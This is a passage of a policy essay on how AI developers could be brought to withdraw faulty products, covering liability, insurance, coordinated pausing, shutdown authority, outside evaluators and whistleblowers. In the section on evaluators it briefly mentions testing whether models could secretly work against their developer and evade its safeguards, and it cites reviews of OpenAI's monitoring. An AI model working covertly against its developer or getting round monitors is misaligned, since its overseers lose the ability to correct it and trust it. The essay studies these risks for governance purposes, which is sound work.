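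The strongest objection to greater liability is that companies may respond by withdrawing useful products. In the 1980s, lawsuits helped drive several makers of childhood vaccines out of the US market. Congress created a compensation fund in 1986, partly to protect the vaccine supply. Liability also has little effect when victims cannot trace the harm to its source or the company cannot pay for it.

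In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that could have been catastrophic. A company that couldn't pay for the harm from a disaster would then pay for some of the risk while it still had the money. But the court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened, and two honest experts' estimates might differ by a factor of a hundred.

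Compulsory insurance is another way to cover harm that a company cannot pay for. In the United States, the operator of a large nuclear reactor must buy about $500 million of private insurance, and if the damage from an accident exceeds that amount, all operators contribute to a shared fund. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care about the others' safety. Critics object that the law also limits the industry's total liability, which leaves some of the risk with the public.

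Insurers may be unwilling to sell similar cover for AI. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some business policies. Anthropic has warned that the whole industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe, so requiring full cover could amount to a ban. A government might accept that result for the most dangerous products, but it should do so openly.

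In the invented example, the company bears 10% of the harm because it is worth $2 billion and an accident would cause $20 billion of damage. If the law made it insure the next $1 billion, an insurer that knew about the fault would charge $40 million to cover the 4% chance of an accident over two months. Keeping the product on sale would then cost the company $120 million, the same as if it bore 15% of the harm.

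| Company's share of the harm | Cost of keeping the product on sale | Withdrawal costs $500 million | Withdrawal costs $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $80 million | Keeps selling | Keeps selling |
| 15% | $120 million | Keeps selling | Withdraws |

Neither change is enough alone, but together they make withdrawal $20 million cheaper than keeping the product on sale. The fallback has the larger effect. To make withdrawal the cheaper option, the insurance requirement would have to cover 62.5% of the damage without the fallback, but only 12.5% with it.

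The example also suggests why companies may prepare too little. At a 10% share, this company would keep selling even with a fallback, so it would gain nothing by preparing for a withdrawal. At 15%, the fallback saves it $20 million if the fault occurs. If such a fault has a 10% chance of occurring each year, the company would pay at most $2 million a year to keep the fallback ready. Society would gain far more, because the withdrawal would prevent $800 million of expected harm. A company may still maintain a fallback for ordinary outages, but otherwise it might take a legal duty or pressure from customers to make it do so.

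With a bond, unlike insurance, the company deposits money or has a bank guarantee it, and loses the money if it causes harm or breaks a condition. No AI law discussed here requires a bond. The best evidence comes from oil and gas. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), by the economist Judson Boomhower, examines a Texas rule that made producers post bonds. Some producers, mostly small ones with poor environmental records, left the market, and environmental outcomes improved.

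The largest AI developers are unlike those small producers. A bond paid from a company's own assets stops the company from spending the money before victims can claim it, but does not increase the total it can lose. A bond could also penalise a failure to withdraw. The company with the fallback and a 10% share would withdraw the faulty product if it were certain to lose a further $25 million by keeping it on sale. But somebody independent would have to decide when the product had become unsafe, and a mistaken decision would punish a company for serving its customers.

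### Stopping together

Rivals' behaviour also affects the calculation, because more than half of the original $500 million came from customers who left. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, researchers in AI governance, proposed a response in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test leading models for dangerous abilities.
2. When a model fails the tests, its developer pauses certain research and development work.
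3. Other developers are told of the result and pause related work.
4. The developers analyse the dangerous ability and put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes only when the safeguards meet agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a pausing scheme. In the weakest, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. Developers could instead sign an agreement to pause, or hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any participant's model fails the auditor's tests. In the strongest version, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

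The scheme mainly covers research and development, so it would have to be extended to products on sale. If all the rivals in the invented example had to stop selling products with the same fault, customers would have little reason to leave. Withdrawal would then cost the company $200 million without a fallback and $50 million with one. Because $50 million is less than $80 million, a company with a fallback would withdraw even if its share of the harm stayed at 10%. A joint announcement might also help protect its share price, since the first company in a cluster of car recalls suffered a larger fall than those that followed.

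Antitrust law is a serious obstacle, because an agreement between competitors to stop supplying a product looks like a cartel. Good intentions may not protect the companies. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe work. The US Supreme Court held that the engineers could not justify restricting competition by claiming that competition itself was dangerous.

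A shared auditor would make the scheme look less like a private bargain, but the developers would still have agreed to obey the auditor. A legal requirement to pause would be safer, because each company would be following the law rather than an agreement with its rivals. Lawmakers could also create a narrow exemption that let companies share evidence of a fault and stop selling affected products, but still forbade them to discuss prices or customers.

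Developers have endorsed some coordination but have not adopted this scheme. In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed coordinated checkpoints as models became more capable, and Perez reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his essay the same day. But OpenAI's pauses that year did not require its competitors to stop. No case yet shows whether companies would keep such a promise while losing customers.

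It may also be hard to decide which rivals' models have the same fault. In O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical incident, the developer asks the industry not to release new models trained with more than 70% of the computing power used for the faulty one. That rule is easy to check, but it could stop a safe large model and miss a dangerous small one. Coordinated withdrawal would also leave customers without a rival's model as a fallback, and a false alarm would disrupt several companies' customers at once.

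### Letting someone else decide

Changing the costs of withdrawal may not help if the people who decide have staked their careers on the product. Perez examined this problem by having two language models from different developers classify reports of harm caused by AI. He found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained. Incident reports may omit what happened later, so the true figure could be lower.

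When a stop was possible but did not happen, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional authority in cases of informational, economic or societal harm. In cases involving physical harm or AI agents, it was mostly the technical ability to stop the system. A better off switch might therefore have done little about GPT-4o, which OpenAI could already remove.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance what would trigger a response. One trigger might be evidence that someone had used a model to design a dangerous new pathogen. Staff would then call an emergency meeting, limit the model to critical customers and move everyone else to its predecessor. Some faults may require an automatic response because people cannot act quickly enough. In 2012, a software fault at the trading firm Knight Capital caused losses of $440 million in less than an hour.

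Companies usually set the triggers in their own safety frameworks, although the product-launch experiments suggest that a rule set by someone else works better. But even a precise rule can backfire. In January 2016, China began automatically halting stock trading when prices fell too far. The halts closed the markets early twice in four days, and officials suspended the system because they feared it was making investors sell faster.

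O'Brien and colleagues suggest a low threshold for mild measures, such as filtering answers, and a high one for a shutdown, because false alarms harm users as well as companies. Staff should also be able to act before a threshold is reached, because nobody can list every possible fault in advance.

A fallback reduces the losses from a false alarm. In the earlier example with an uncertain fault, the company would withdraw the product before investigating only if it bore more than about 81% of the harm. With the fallback described above, that threshold falls to about 16%. The company with a 15% share would still narrowly prefer to wait, so the combination that makes it withdraw the product for a known fault is not quite enough when the fault is uncertain.

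A trigger is also useless if the only person allowed to act on it cannot be reached. In an incident that O'Brien and colleagues describe, a model begins to behave strangely at one in the morning. By five, the security team has concluded that someone has hacked the service, but the chief executive is asleep. The team leader consults the response plan and shuts the model down without further permission. The team later discovers that the model itself caused the problem.

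Some companies have given front-line staff the authority to halt production or sales. Toyota let any worker on its production line pull a cord to stop the line, and Amazon has let customer-service staff remove products after reports of defects. Less is publicly known about who has this authority at AI developers. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* found that published documents named an executive who could allow a model's early use inside the company, but nobody who could pause or restrict that use. The companies may have given somebody that authority without disclosing it.

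Employees who have the authority to switch off a product may still not do it. Perez describes a man who became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026. People walked past for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Employees at an AI company might likewise assume that someone else is responsible, or fear losing their jobs if they are wrong. The company could make one named person on each shift responsible for deciding whether to switch the product off, and promise not to punish honest mistakes.

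The main objection to letting junior employees shut down a product is that one of them could cut off a hospital's service because of a faulty reading. One safeguard would be to limit the employee's shutdown to a few hours, after which senior staff would have to confirm it or restore the service. They should need evidence that the product is safe before restoring it, or they could reverse any shutdown they found inconvenient.

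### Evaluators inside companies

Outside evaluators have less to lose from a withdrawal than employees who own shares. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that six large technology companies pledged in a voluntary White House accord to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

Anthropic has gone further by giving six METR researchers access to its internal systems similar to what its own risk-assessment staff have. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can ask it to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's design, but METR can tell the public about the removals and say whether it thinks they were justified. Evaluators with less access have fewer rights, and those on the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels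 need its permission to publish.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would detect this. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access. For example, Apollo cannot publish what an employee says unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

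The companies did not concede these rights easily. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Both companies have trade secrets to protect, but those secrets may include details that show how dangerous a model is.

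Financial ties to a developer can also compromise an evaluator. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work and already had a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued that an evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer. An industry levy could fund evaluations without letting each company choose and pay its own evaluator.

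The size of the task is another problem. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs says six people cannot audit a leading AI developer. His company sells security services, but his point is reasonable because METR's team has to read internal documents as well as run its own tests. NPR also quotes researchers who doubt that tests can predict how a model will behave in the real world.

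METR and Redwood's earlier review of OpenAI's monitoring is evidence that outsiders can find weaknesses a company has missed. The published terms of the new arrangements cover access and publication but do not give evaluators the power to withdraw a product. OpenAI's first assessments also focus on training and internal use. The assessments could still make it harder for managers to claim they did not know of any danger.

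Medical trials show what a stronger role might look like. O'Brien and colleagues point to trials of Covid-19 vaccines and treatments that companies paused after participants fell ill. Independent safety boards reviewed the cases and recommended whether to restart. The process protected participants but could be slow. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in several countries to continue one trial. A similar delay could be harmful if people depended on the product under investigation.

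### Protecting employees who speak up

Employees may learn of a fault before evaluators do. California's SB 53 protects workers responsible for managing serious safety risks from retaliation if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel and update those who use it on the investigation. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An employee worried about scattered mental health crises might therefore have to rely on the protection for reporting breaches, or on another law.

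A dispute at OpenAI shows why employees may hesitate to speak up. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the company dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

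Companies can fairly object to unlimited protection for whistleblowers, because an employee could reveal customers' data or publish instructions for defeating a safeguard. A secure channel to a regulator or an approved evaluator would reduce that danger. It would also give employees someone to tell before they had enough evidence for a public accusation. A warning would still lead to a product's withdrawal only if the person who received it was able and willing to act.

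### After the product is gone

Some harm continues after a withdrawal. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring system from 2013 to 2019 to look for fraud in childcare benefits. *AI Debris* recounts that the authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of whom had to repay large sums. By 2021, after the authority had stopped using the system, the government had compensated fewer than half of the recognised victims.

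The paper's decommissioning protocol is meant to deal with the problems that remain after an organisation withdraws a system. The organisation would record why it withdrew the system, preserve the system's outputs and logs, compare its intended and actual uses, and review accidents and near misses. It would then check whether the system had corrupted records, changed working methods or weakened employees' skills. People harmed by past decisions would have a way to challenge them, and a named officer would be responsible for the remaining risks. Finally, the organisation would make repairs, tell the public what had changed and keep the lessons for future purchases.

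The developer of a hosted model could not do all of this alone. If an insurer had used a faulty model to label thousands of claims as suspicious, the labels would stay in the insurer's records after the developer switched the model off. The developer could preserve its logs and warn customers, but the insurer would have to find and correct the affected claims. Keeping the logs long enough might also conflict with promises to delete customers' data.

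*AI Debris* does not report that any organisation has adopted the protocol, and suggests that few would do so voluntarily. Adopters would have to produce the evidence "most likely to be used against them." A company that kept a candid record would risk lawsuits and bad publicity that a competitor without one would avoid. The requirement could therefore give managers another reason not to withdraw a product, unless they also had to document decisions to leave one on sale.

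The paper suggests that governments and large customers make the protocol a condition of licences or contracts. It also proposes some legal protection for honest reports, citing aviation, where people can report certain mistakes without the usual penalties. Without that protection, according to the paper, the companies most likely to adopt the protocol would be those with the least to hide. Lawmakers would have to draw the protection narrowly so that a company could not use a report to avoid compensating people its product had harmed.
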